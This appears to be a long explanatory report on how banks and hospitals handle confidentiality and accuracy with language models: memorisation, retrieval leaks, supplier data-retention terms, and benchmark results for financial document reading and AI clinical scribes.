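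A correct prediction does not prove that the model memorized a particular patient's record. In one case it predicted HIV after a laboratory result common in people with HIV, as any doctor might have. In a more troubling case, the prompt gave little more than a patient's age, 48, and a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues marked such cases for further checks, because a wrong association learned from many patients can look the same as a memorized record of one.

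*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (November 2026) separated memorisation from general medical knowledge more cleanly. The researchers compared patients the model had trained on with patients it had never seen. Giving the model more of a record helped it reconstruct the rest about equally for both groups, so most of what it produced was general medical knowledge. They also planted random labels in some patients' records, which the model could know only by memorising them. It retained these weakly, and only as a pattern across the whole group. That is reassuring for the model they tested, but the team could not say whether longer training or a larger model would change the result.

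A model kept in-house can still repeat its training records. The weights are in effect another copy of those records, so a firm should limit who can query the model as strictly as it limits who can read the records. Deleting data is also harder, because removing a customer's letter from a fine-tuned model may require retraining it.

### Careless retrieval and unapproved tools

Retrieval keeps records out of the model's weights but can reveal them to employees who shouldn't see them. Suppose a bank puts all its documents into one searchable archive. An analyst on the trading floor asks about a company's prospects, and the search finds the three passages that best match the question. One is from a confidential memo about a takeover the bank is advising on. The software adds it to the prompt, and the model summarises it for the analyst. The bank may have broken the law on inside information,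 even though nobody hacked into the archive.

Instructing the model not to reveal confidential text is a poor defence, because the model has already received it. The software should store a list of permitted readers with each passage and search only the passages that the person asking may read. These lists need frequent updates. If the archive copies permissions only once a week, someone who changes department can read their former department's files until the next copy. There are few public figures on how often such leaks happen in banks or hospitals, partly because an institution that finds one has little reason to publish it.

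Building the searchable archive can expose far more text than using it, because a smaller model has to convert every passage into a list of numbers. If a firm rents that model too, converting a million 400-token passages means sending 400 million tokens outside the firm before anyone asks a question. Running the model in-house avoids this, and such models are usually small enough for modest machines.

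Confidential data can also leave the firm when a member of staff pastes a client's file into a personal chatbot account, which the firm's contracts do not cover. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* points out that employees who used personal ChatGPT accounts for work in 2025 may have put their employers' information under the court's order. Nobody knows how many did, since a firm can't count accounts it doesn't control. Blocking websites helps on office computers but not on private phones, so giving staff an equally good approved tool probably works better than a ban alone. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, both on Lopatto's list in 2023, now have in-house assistants that run on outside companies' models.

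### Which protection closes which route?

| Protection | Supplier stores the text | Supplier trains on it | Firm's tuned model repeats records | Retrieval shows the wrong person | Staff use unapproved tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-training clause | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zero data retention | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Private cloud instance | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Self-hosting | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
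| Removing identifiers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Encrypted processing in hardware | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |

The contracts and hardware that suppliers offer do nothing about the last three routes, which depend on the firm's own discipline.

A no-training clause is the easiest protection to get, since the big suppliers include it in their business terms. It does not stop a supplier from keeping the customer's text or using it to test a product, unless it also prohibits those practices.

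Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep a copy of the customer's data and so can't train on it later, but there are exceptions that buyers should check for. OpenAI offers this option only to eligible API customers, and it still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report. Some API functions also store conversations so that customers can continue them later.

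A private cloud instance is a model that a cloud company such as Amazon runs in a customer's separate account, often without passing any text to the model's maker. A bank that already keeps its records with that cloud company can then use the model without giving its data to another company. The cloud company still handles the text, and the model's maker can set conditions on how the model is used.

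Self-hosting removes the supplier, but it usually costs more and makes the firm responsible for security. Rob Gregory, who runs information security at the advisory company Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility, right?" A firm with weak security might reasonably decide that its data is safer with a large cloud company.

Removing identifiers makes a leak less harmful, however it happens. HIPAA recognises two methods. A firm can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full dates and most addresses, provided it knows of no way to identify the patients from what is left. Or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing names and dates before training would probably have weakened the attack Ronaghi and colleagues used, which started from those details.

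Software can do most of the work of removing identifiers, but it has to find nearly all of them. Suppose a clinical note has 20 identifiers and a filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99^20, or 82%, so 18% of such notes would still contain at least one. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) advertises its Privacy Filter as having the best precision in its tests, meaning that what it flags is usually personal information. But a hospital needs to know what share of personal information the filter misses.

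The insurer could replace the policyholder's name in the burst-pipe letter with "Person 1", keep the key linking the two, and restore the name when the reply arrives. The rest of the letter might still identify her to a neighbour. The text also remains personal data for the insurer under the GDPR, because the insurer holds the key.

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect text while a model is processing it. A firm can encrypt text on its way to the supplier and in storage, but the model needs readable text to answer. The chip therefore sets up a sealed area of memory that the computer's operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the firm's software gets a signed fingerprint of the program running inside from the chip, and it releases the key only if the fingerprint matches a version the firm trusts. The chip then decrypts the text, runs the model and encrypts the reply. Nvidia's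 data-centre chips have supported this since the H100 generation. The protection depends on the chip having no exploitable flaw, and on someone having checked that the program inside does not send copies elsewhere.

### Are the newest models sold with zero data retention?

Until June 2026 a large bank could usually get zero data retention on any model it rented. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that the company would keep all prompts and outputs of such models for 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Those agreements still covered older models, so in practice a firm had to give up zero retention to use the newest ones.

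Anthropic's reason for keeping logs was to detect misuse. A hacker can split an attack into many harmless-looking requests spread over several accounts, so a system that checks each request without keeping a record will miss the pattern. Thieves can also use a bank's stolen login details. The argument is sound, but it did not require Anthropic to hold the logs itself.

An adviser who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini anonymously that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms doing sensitive work had begun to demand new guarantees, use the models less, or stop using them. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) reported more cautiously that the firms could restrict or stop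 their use of the models.

In August, OpenAI committed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system's automated checks look for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's computers or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The company was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin rolling it out in September.

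Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, describes a design in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of these logs and send any warning to the customer's security team, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the text. More than 100 customers helped shape the design, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks.

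The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the warnings contain neither prompts nor responses, and that the cloud company runs the checks on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. The customer pays for the storage.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, data sent to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, is currently stored for at least 30 days by default. Eligible firms can have zero data retention for internal applications, but only for a limited time while they move to the new system, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The storage rule does not apply to Claude Opus 5.5, so a firm with a zero-retention agreement can keep using that model on the old terms.

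Hospitals have separate conditions. According to Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers*, the newest models require 30-day data storage unless Anthropic has expressly authorised otherwise. A hospital with a BAA can use these models through Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API and in certain other products.

Moving the logs to the customer also moves some legal risk. A court that wanted a bank's conversations would probably have to ask the bank, which could object on its own behalf. But the bank would then hold conversations it would not have under plain zero data retention, and someone suing the bank could ask for them.

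### Does confidentiality require training from scratch?

Bloomberg gave confidentiality as a reason for having its own model. David Rosenberg, a co-author of the BloombergGPT paper, told a podcast in July 2023 that OpenAI's API did not suit the company because "we have data we don't want to send out". He concluded that in-house models were better for internal and sensitive use. Belitsoft's *Bloomberg's AI is Live. It Just Isn't BloombergGPT* quotes the interview.

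That is a good argument for controlling the computers on which a model runs, but it has no bearing on who should have trained the model. If Bloomberg downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, a confidential question stays within the company, just as it does with BloombergGPT.

Firms had more reason to train their own models in 2023 than they do now. The open models Bloomberg could have downloaded were weak, as its own tests showed, and some had licences that barred commercial use. Firms can now choose from much better open models.

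Training a model in-house does not help much with secrecy, because it can put confidential records into the model's weights. BloombergGPT mostly avoided this risk because little of its training text was secret. A hospital that trained a model on its notes to protect privacy could end up with a bigger privacy problem than one that downloaded a model and kept the notes in a searchable archive.

A firm that trains from scratch knows exactly what went into its model, while a downloaded model might contain faults or hidden behaviour that its maker never disclosed. That risk is a reason to test the downloaded model and restrict what it can connect to, but it hardly justifies the cost of training one.

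Self-hosting also means using a weaker model, because the strongest ones are not available for download. A bank could sensibly run an open-weight model for its most confidential files and rent a stronger one, with zero data retention, for everything else.

### When AI companies ask for the data

Banks have also begun to worry about AI companies openly asking for data. General-purpose models learn little about how banks decide on difficult loans, because banks don't publish that information. In December 2025 *The Information* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing deals to license specialised data. The examples in its article *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* included OpenAI's talks with Revvity, which makes diagnostic products, and Xero, an accounting software company.

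A year later many firms were refusing to share their data with AI labs. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from finance, biotechnology and energy companies to build expert-level AI in those fields, but that many companies don't trust them with it. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026), a summary of that report from 2 December, says that a major American financial services firm, a large utility and a business software company had each turned down a request for fear of helping to train a future competitor.

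We can't tell from three unnamed refusals how common this is, but the fear has some basis. Anthropic already sells ready-made agents for financial work, which brings it closer to competing with the software companies and advisers whose expertise it wants. It is less of a threat to banks' lending, which also requires capital and a licence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in July that firms "pay for intelligence twice", once in money and once in the knowledge they reveal. Microsoft sells competing AI products, so the warning was also a sales pitch.

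A firm can refuse to license its material for training, and a no-training clause still covers the text it sends in ordinary use, so such licensing is not a leak. Privacy law would often prevent a bank from licensing identifiable customer records for this purpose. The bank can sell its know-how, such as old credit memos with the names removed or its rules for spotting fraud, but it can't take that back once another company has trained on it. According to PYMNTS, the AI companies are looking for ways to acquire such expertise without asking firms to hand over their data.

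Bloomberg now faces the same question as a supplier. If a client opts in, Bloomberg's Terminal assistant, ASKB, can search the client's own research notes, security lists and financial models. A-Team Insight reports that Bloomberg may then use this content to evaluate and develop the product. Without further consent, it will not train generative models on the content to generate, display, summarise or reproduce it.

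That wording is narrower than a flat promise not to train. It appears to allow other uses, such as improving the search that decides which documents to show. ASKB also runs on several companies' models and clouds, so an investment firm should ask which of them will process its notes, and in which countries. Bloomberg negotiates such details with each client.

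## How reliably do models read financial records?

Models are now very good at copying a figure out of a clean company filing, but much less reliable with poor scans and with questions that take many steps to answer. In April 2026 Bloomberg polled more than 100 senior people from UK financial firms at one of its events. Half named invented facts and wrong numbers as their main barrier to using AI, A-Team Insight reports.

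### What makes the documents hard

The company filings in one widely used test average 143 pages, or about 117,000 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), a paper on searching company archives. The figure an analyst wants may be in a single table cell.

Software usually converts each page to text before a language model reads it, and a table that runs over two pages often comes out as two tables, the second without column headings or units. Conversion can just as easily change a number's sign. Accountants print negative numbers in brackets, so (1,200) is a loss of 1,200, and a converter that drops the brackets turns the loss into a profit.

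Some figures have more than one correct value. A company that sells a division usually restates the previous year's revenue without it, so its 2025 report gives a different figure for 2024 revenue than its 2024 report did. A footnote can also change what a total means, for example by excluding leases from "total borrowings".

Documents from several countries introduce further sources of error. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), a study of the checks that banks run on their customers, attributes its pipeline's errors mainly to three causes. Companies use different words for the same item (revenue, income, sales). Bad scans and handwriting corrupt the text, sometimes so badly that the search never finds the right page. The software also mixes up units, such as the Indonesian *ribuan* (thousands) and *juta* (millions).

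Many questions also need several of these readings in a row, so small error rates add up. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time gets a six-step calculation right about 83% of the time (0.97^6).

### One missed unit in a credit memo

Suppose a haulage company asks a bank for a loan. Under the bank's rules, a borrower's total debt should be no more than 3.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A model reads the company's accounts and drafts the credit memo, the document the bank's lenders base their decision on.

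The accounts are in whole dollars, except for the note on leases, which is in thousands. The table in that note runs across two pages, with the words "in thousands" on the first and the total, 12,000, on the second. The model reads the total as $12,000 instead of $12 million.

| | Correct reading | Unit missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | $30,000,000 | $30,000,000 |
| Lease obligations | $12,000,000 | $12,000 |
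| Total debt | $42,000,000 | $30,012,000 |
| Yearly earnings | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Debt divided by earnings | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The memo then gives the company's debt as 3.0 times earnings, a plausible figure within the bank's limit. The model copied every digit and did the arithmetic correctly. If it had made the same unit error with the earnings, the ratio would have come out at 4,200 and anyone would have noticed. Unit errors are most dangerous when the misread amount is one part of a larger sum.

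### FinanceBench and the value of the right page

*FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first serious tests of how well models answer questions about financial records. Finance specialists wrote or extracted 10,231 questions about 40 American listed companies, such as "What is Boeing's FY2022 cost of goods sold?" The team marked 2,400 answers by hand, covering 16 model set-ups on the same 150 questions. They accepted small rounding differences and correct amounts given in another unit, but marked an answer wrong if its reasoning contradicted the evidence, even when the final figure was correct.

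| Set-up | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, searching all the filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Llama 2, searching all the filings | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, searching only the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the whole filing in the prompt | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given the right pages | 85% | 15% | 0% |

GPT-4 Turbo failed on 81% of questions when it used the ordinary search, and on 15% when it was given the right pages. Retrieval therefore caused about 66 of every 81 failures, while misreading, arithmetic and reasoning errors together caused at most 15.

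These models are long out of date, and so is Islam and colleagues' objection that putting a whole filing into the prompt is too slow and expensive. At November 2026 prices, sending a 117,000-token filing to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs under 30 cents, and a second question soon afterwards costs about a cent if the supplier has cached the text. A firm with a question about one known document can often skip the search and send the whole document.

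### Analysts' questions, 2025 and 2026

Each FinanceBench question concerns a single document, but analysts more often have to find and combine several. Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) designed *Finance Agent Benchmark* to test this. Experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote 537 questions, and other experts checked them. The models worked as agents with web search and access to the US regulator's database of company filings. A language model marked each answer against a list of points from the expert's answer and checked for contradictions.

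When the test launched, the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 46.8% across nine types of question. It took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, while the experts took about 17 minutes and cost $25.66. The experts' answers were the answer key, so the test does not measure their own accuracy.

Vals AI, the company behind the test, still runs it. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.4%. Vals AI then replaced the easier questions, and in June Gemini 3.5 Flash led *Finance Agent v2* with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. The top score fell because the test got harder, so you can't tell from the two scores whether models improved in between. Both scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and the other models released this autumn.

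The new version has 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Three models from different companies mark each answer against weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", and an answer that fails one gets no credit. If only answers that pass every check count, the best models score about 46%.

Scores vary widely by type of work. The best models score above 70% on summarising filings, comparing results with forecasts and simple calculations. They score 45% to 50% on adjusting company figures to a common basis. No model scores above 23% on financial modelling or on pricing past takeovers.

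Some of the lost marks may reflect the marking scheme. One question was whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to refund customers in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe refunds when they spend too small a share of premiums on care, usually less than 80% or 85%. According to the answer key, Centene owed nothing in either year. A model calculated the company-wide shares as 86.2% and 91.9%, which fits the key, but added that the rule applies state by state and cited a news report of $87.5 million in refunds in Missouri. The model failed both checks on refunds, though a bank's compliance officer might well have preferred its answer.

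Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, consider simple extraction from filings largely solved and tested open-ended investment research instead, using 220 questions with 11,543 yes-or-no criteria. The best system met 56.0% of the criteria, against 49.2% for Claude Fable 5, but its lead deserves some suspicion because its developer, Samaya AI, also built the test. The best score for finding companies that match a description was only 33%, because an agent has to find everything relevant and can't stop at the first good source.

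### Scanned records

The filings of large American companies come as clean text, while loan files and old statements often come as scans. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury accounts, about 118,500 pages. Each of the 70 questions had one numerical answer. The agent had to find the right volume in a copy of Dropbox, send pages to a document-reading service and reply within 30 minutes. A program marked the answers, and dollar amounts had to be correct to within about a dollar.

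Claude Opus 5.5 got 64.8% right, Gemini 4 Argon 60.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 51.4%. The weakest agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, got 16.7%. Most failures were wrong numbers rather than missing ones, and the most common cause was a misread digit.

One question was about the balance of the unemployment trust fund in June 1945. The correct answer was $6,679,298,407.45, but in 16 of 30 attempts the agents read a faint 8 as a 6 and answered $6,679,296,407.45. An error of $2,000 would hardly matter in most decisions, but a scanner can blur the first digit as easily as the seventh. In *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of how well models transcribe financial pages, a model copied 21,429,000 as 21,829,000 on a page that the human reviewer thought it had otherwise handled well.

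The agents differed most in how well they handled poor scans. GPT-6.1 Sol got 73% right on clear scans and 25% on the blurriest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 54% to 12%, while the more expensive Opus 5.5 barely changed, from 62% to 60%. The more expensive model may therefore be worth its price for a bank with poor scans but not for one with clean scans.

Models also make mistakes on shorter documents. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models on bank cheques. Most read the amounts well but struggled with dates, because a cheque often has several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the correct dates but also listed 686 wrong ones alongside 304 right ones. Small open-weight models that the researchers had fine-tuned on cheques matched or beat the commercial systems on dates, because they had learned which date to copy. Like the small labeller that beat GPT-4 at finding names, they benefited from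 specialising in a narrow, steady task.

### Where the remaining errors arise

The tests use different categories, but together they allow a rough division.

Retrieval caused most failures in 2023, but it is now a minor problem when the document is easy to identify. In the Treasury test, the agents typically found the right volume and passed it to the reader within a minute. Retrieval remains a serious problem in open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance how many documents matter.

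On scanned records, most errors come from misreading. Arithmetic seems to matter much less, probably because agents can use a calculator or write a program. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 36% of the Treasury look-ups right, but 65% of the questions about percentages and 76% of those that needed statistics. These groups of questions are small, though, and a slightly misread digit often barely changes a percentage, which inflates the arithmetic scores. Weaker models still struggle with arithmetic. On one valuation in Vals AI's test, GPT-5.4 Nano spent 27 turns doing one calculation at a time, and its final figures were close but not close enough to count as correct.

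Reasoning errors are the hardest to remove. They include choosing the wrong definition of earnings, missing an industry convention and comparing companies on different bases. The scores below 23% are for tasks that involve this kind of reasoning but also require long chains of arithmetic.

### Credit files, money-laundering cases and client emails

An error in a credit file can harm the bank or the borrower. The haulage company's misread leases would lead the bank to lend too much. The opposite mistake, reading a $12,000 lease as $12 million, would lead it to refuse a sound business. American lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so a rejected borrower has some chance of spotting the wrong figure, but one who gets a loan by mistake is unlikely to report the error.

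In money-laundering investigations, some errors matter even more than others. A bank's monitoring system might flag a string of cash deposits just under $10,000, the level at which American banks must report them. An investigator gathers the customer's account history, identity documents and links to other accounts, then either closes the case or reports it to the authorities. An agent such as the one FIS sells can collect and summarise these records. Misreading a $9,500 deposit as $9,600 would make no difference to the case, but leaving out a page with six such deposits could hide the pattern.

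Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this job. If 50 of 1,000 alerts involve real crime, software that closed every case would be right 95% of the time but miss all 50. A bank needs to know how many of the 50 the agent would miss, and it can learn that only by having people reinvestigate a sample of closed cases.

FIS and Amalgamated Bank expect investigation time to fall by 98%, PYMNTS reports. That projection is about speed, not accuracy. A case that takes five hours today would take six minutes, which may be enough time to read a summary but hardly enough to check it against the records.

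An assumed error rate of 1% on Barclays' reported 120,000 client emails a day would mean 1,200 mishandled each day. Most would cause a short delay, but a customer who writes "I don't recognise these two payments" can lose money if the software files the message as a routine question about a statement.

### Checks that suit numbers

Numbers are easier to check than prose because ordinary software can do much of the checking. Tambi and colleagues found a good reason not to use another language model for this. When they gave one the correct answers to the Treasury test and had it do the marking, it marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them one digit off. This casts some doubt on the scores in other tests that were marked by models.

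**Tracing** requires the model to give a document, page, row, column and unit with each figure, and a program then looks for the figure in that place. Bloomberg does something similar in ASKB, its assistant on the Terminal. Wayne Barlow told A-Team Insight that the company can check whether a number in a summary came from a cited source, down to the bullet point. Bloomberg also counts users' complaints about factual errors separately from complaints about presentation or relevance. It publishes no accuracy figures for ASKB, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the check catches.

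Code should also do the arithmetic. The model picks the inputs and writes the formula, and a program calculates the result, which makes the steps easy to repeat. Each input should keep its unit so that the program can convert thousands to dollars before adding. The format of the retrieved text can matter too. *Bad Genius* (2026) used an automated process to improve the instructions and tools around a model that answered questions about Treasury documents. The first improvement raised the score by about 8 points, but when only the format of the retrieved text changed, the improved version scored 5 points below the original. The paper conjectures that the improved version may have come to rely on units and notes appearing in their usual position. A firm that changes its document converter should therefore run its tests again.

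Reconciling means comparing a figure with others that must agree with it. For the 1945 trust fund balance, receipts minus withdrawals, the grand total minus the railroad account, and the sum of the 51 state and territory balances all give the same figure, with the 8 in it. A bank statement's opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal its closing balance, so a missing page shows up at once. A person should review any mismatch, because the document itself may be wrong. In 7 of the 70 Treasury questions, the printed figure disagreed with the table's own totals.

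| Mistake | Tracing to the source | Arithmetic by code | Reconciling totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Catches it | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| Missed "in thousands" | Misses it unless it checks the unit | Misses it | Catches it if the balance sheet repeats the amount |
| Misread digit in a scan | Catches it only against the page image | Misses it | Catches it if the table has totals |
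| Figure from the wrong year | Catches it only if it checks the column heading | Misses it | Misses it, since last year's column adds up too |
| Slip in a sum | Misses it | Prevents it | Often catches it |
| Wrong definition of earnings | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Running the same model again is a weak check, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In the Treasury test, there were 72 cases in which an agent gave the same wrong number on all three attempts at a question. Checking with a different model may help more. Between them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon solved 62 of the 70 questions at least once, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57, though the pair had six attempts at each question and Opus had three.

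When these checks fail or the evidence is missing, the system should decline to answer, because a bank would rather have a missing balance than a wrong one. In FinanceBench, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 found equally few correct answers when they searched all the filings, but Llama 2 gave five times as many wrong ones. In the Treasury results, Opus scored higher than Argon but gave about 29 wrong numbers per 100 attempts, compared with about 12 for Argon. Argon mostly avoided errors by running out of time rather than through good judgement.

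How often a system should decline to answer depends on what a mistake costs. If an analyst can answer a question correctly for *R* dollars and an undetected error costs *C* dollars, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below *R / C*. At the $25.66 that an expert's answer cost in the 2025 test, the limit is about 2.6% for a $1,000 error and about 0.03% for a $100,000 one. None of the systems in these tests has an error rate near 0.03%, so a person still has to check the numbers behind a large loan decision.

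## How reliably do models write and summarise clinical notes?

A doubtful statement in a clinical note is harder to check than a doubtful financial figure, which an analyst can compare with the totals around it. Most of a note's contents come from a private conversation between the patient and the doctor, and unless someone keeps a recording, the only other record is their memory.

### From the microphone to the signature

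Suppose a 61-year-old man sees his doctor about tiredness, and his wife comes with him. An ambient scribe drafts the note from their conversation. The draft reads well but contains five mistakes.

| What happened in the room | What the draft contains | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| He says his father had diabetes | "History of diabetes" | Wrong attribution |
| He says he has had no chest pain | "Reports chest pain" | Lost negation |
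| He mentions, putting on his coat, that aspirin gives him hives | Nothing | Omission |
| Nobody talks about smoking | "Advised to stop smoking" | Hallucination |
| The doctor presses his ankles and silently notes swelling | Nothing | Omission |

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how AI scribes work, explains that each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. Software that only listens can't record a patient's swollen ankles unless the doctor mentions them. It may also miss a remark made at the door, or a murmured "mm-hm" that was the patient's only answer to a question about allergies.

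Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript by choosing the most probable words. Errors are most common with drug names, because many are rare and sound alike. The software also has to work out who is speaking. If it confuses a patient with his wife, her medicine can end up in his note even if every word in the transcript is correct.

When a language model condenses the transcript into a note, it can record a father's illness as the patient's, drop a "no", or add advice that doctors usually give in such visits but this doctor didn't. The doctor's review before signing is the last chance to catch these errors.

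Speech recognition can also invent text. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts the study and notes that the rate was higher for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. A scribe can avoid much of this by detecting and skipping silence.

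### How often do drafts contain errors?

The most detailed count of errors covers only the writing stage. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from typed transcripts, mostly of mock consultations with a family doctor, under 18 different set-ups. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

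Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those were major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they made up more than three quarters of all major errors.

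Because each note has many sentences, these small percentages come to about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. If no note had more than one major error, roughly four notes in five would contain a major hallucination or omission. The 3.45% omission rate also understates the share of useful information left out, because many sentences in a consultation are greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

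This team counted lost negations as hallucinations, and they made up 30% of the total. Other researchers classify them differently, which is one reason hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare.

The number of errors depended heavily on the prompt. One revision told the model, among other things, to list important negative findings and to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. Over the same 25 consultations, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another change that sounded just as careful, making the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, raised major hallucinations to 25 and major omissions to 47. A hospital therefore can't assume that a supplier's update to a scribe has improved it without testing it.

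All the authors worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe. They conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than doctors make in their own notes, based on published figures. In their own comparison, the doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested whole products by playing recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one, then checking the notes against a list of key facts for each visit. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions. The four commercial products' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors each, but only a fifth of those, fewer than three per visit, affected the note. The notes averaged 16.4 errors, so most note errors probably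 arose when the language model wrote the note.

Some of the omissions were dangerous. Two of the five scribes left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic, but the free scribe's note listed admission as something to consider and antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. All five scribes recorded the same fact correctly only 36% of the time, so a doctor who learns one scribe's habits can't rely on that knowledge after switching to another.

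A smaller simulation, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, also found that most errors were omissions. Two products made 127 errors in 44 drafts, including 88 omissions, and 13 drafts had no errors.

The best figures for an AI scribe in daily use come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026). In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Another left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

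| Test | How people looked for errors | What they counted as serious | Serious errors per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript | Could change diagnosis or treatment | 82 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders used a list of key facts | Could cause moderate or severe harm | About 300 |
| Davis pilot | The treating doctor judged from memory, usually the same day | Could cause serious or imminent harm | 6 |

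The scribe at Davis wasn't necessarily fifty times safer than those in the simulated visits. The Davis doctors relied on memory and typically completed the rating form in 38 seconds, so they probably missed some omissions. They had also volunteered to try the scribe. The simulated visits included emergencies such as sepsis, where any missing fact can be dangerous, and their average includes the free scribe, which made about twice as many errors as the others. The true rate for ordinary visits probably lies between the two studies' rates, but nobody can give it precisely.

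Clinicians' notes were clearly better than AI scribes' in a test by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five acted visits, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who had written which. The human notes scored higher for every visit. The largest gap was for a visit about back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, Federal Practitioner reports. However, the clinicians weren't working in a busy clinic, which probably improved their notes. The hospital system's contracts also prevented the researchers from comparing the vendors.

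Scores of this kind can also hide errors. The test used a version of the PDQI-9 questionnaire, which asks raters to judge qualities such as whether a note is thorough, well organised and concise. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, researchers at Suki, an AI scribe company, argue that the questionnaire misses significant errors and omissions. Suki has a commercial interest in how buyers judge scribes, but Anderson and colleagues' results support its argument. The most accurate scribe they tested got 16.7% of the key facts wrong or left them out, and scored 35.0 out of 45 on the questionnaire. Another scribe, with an error rate of 22.1%, scored 39.4.

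Most of these results come from GPT-4 or from AI scribes sold in 2024 and early 2025. Suppliers have since moved to stronger models, so error rates may well have fallen.

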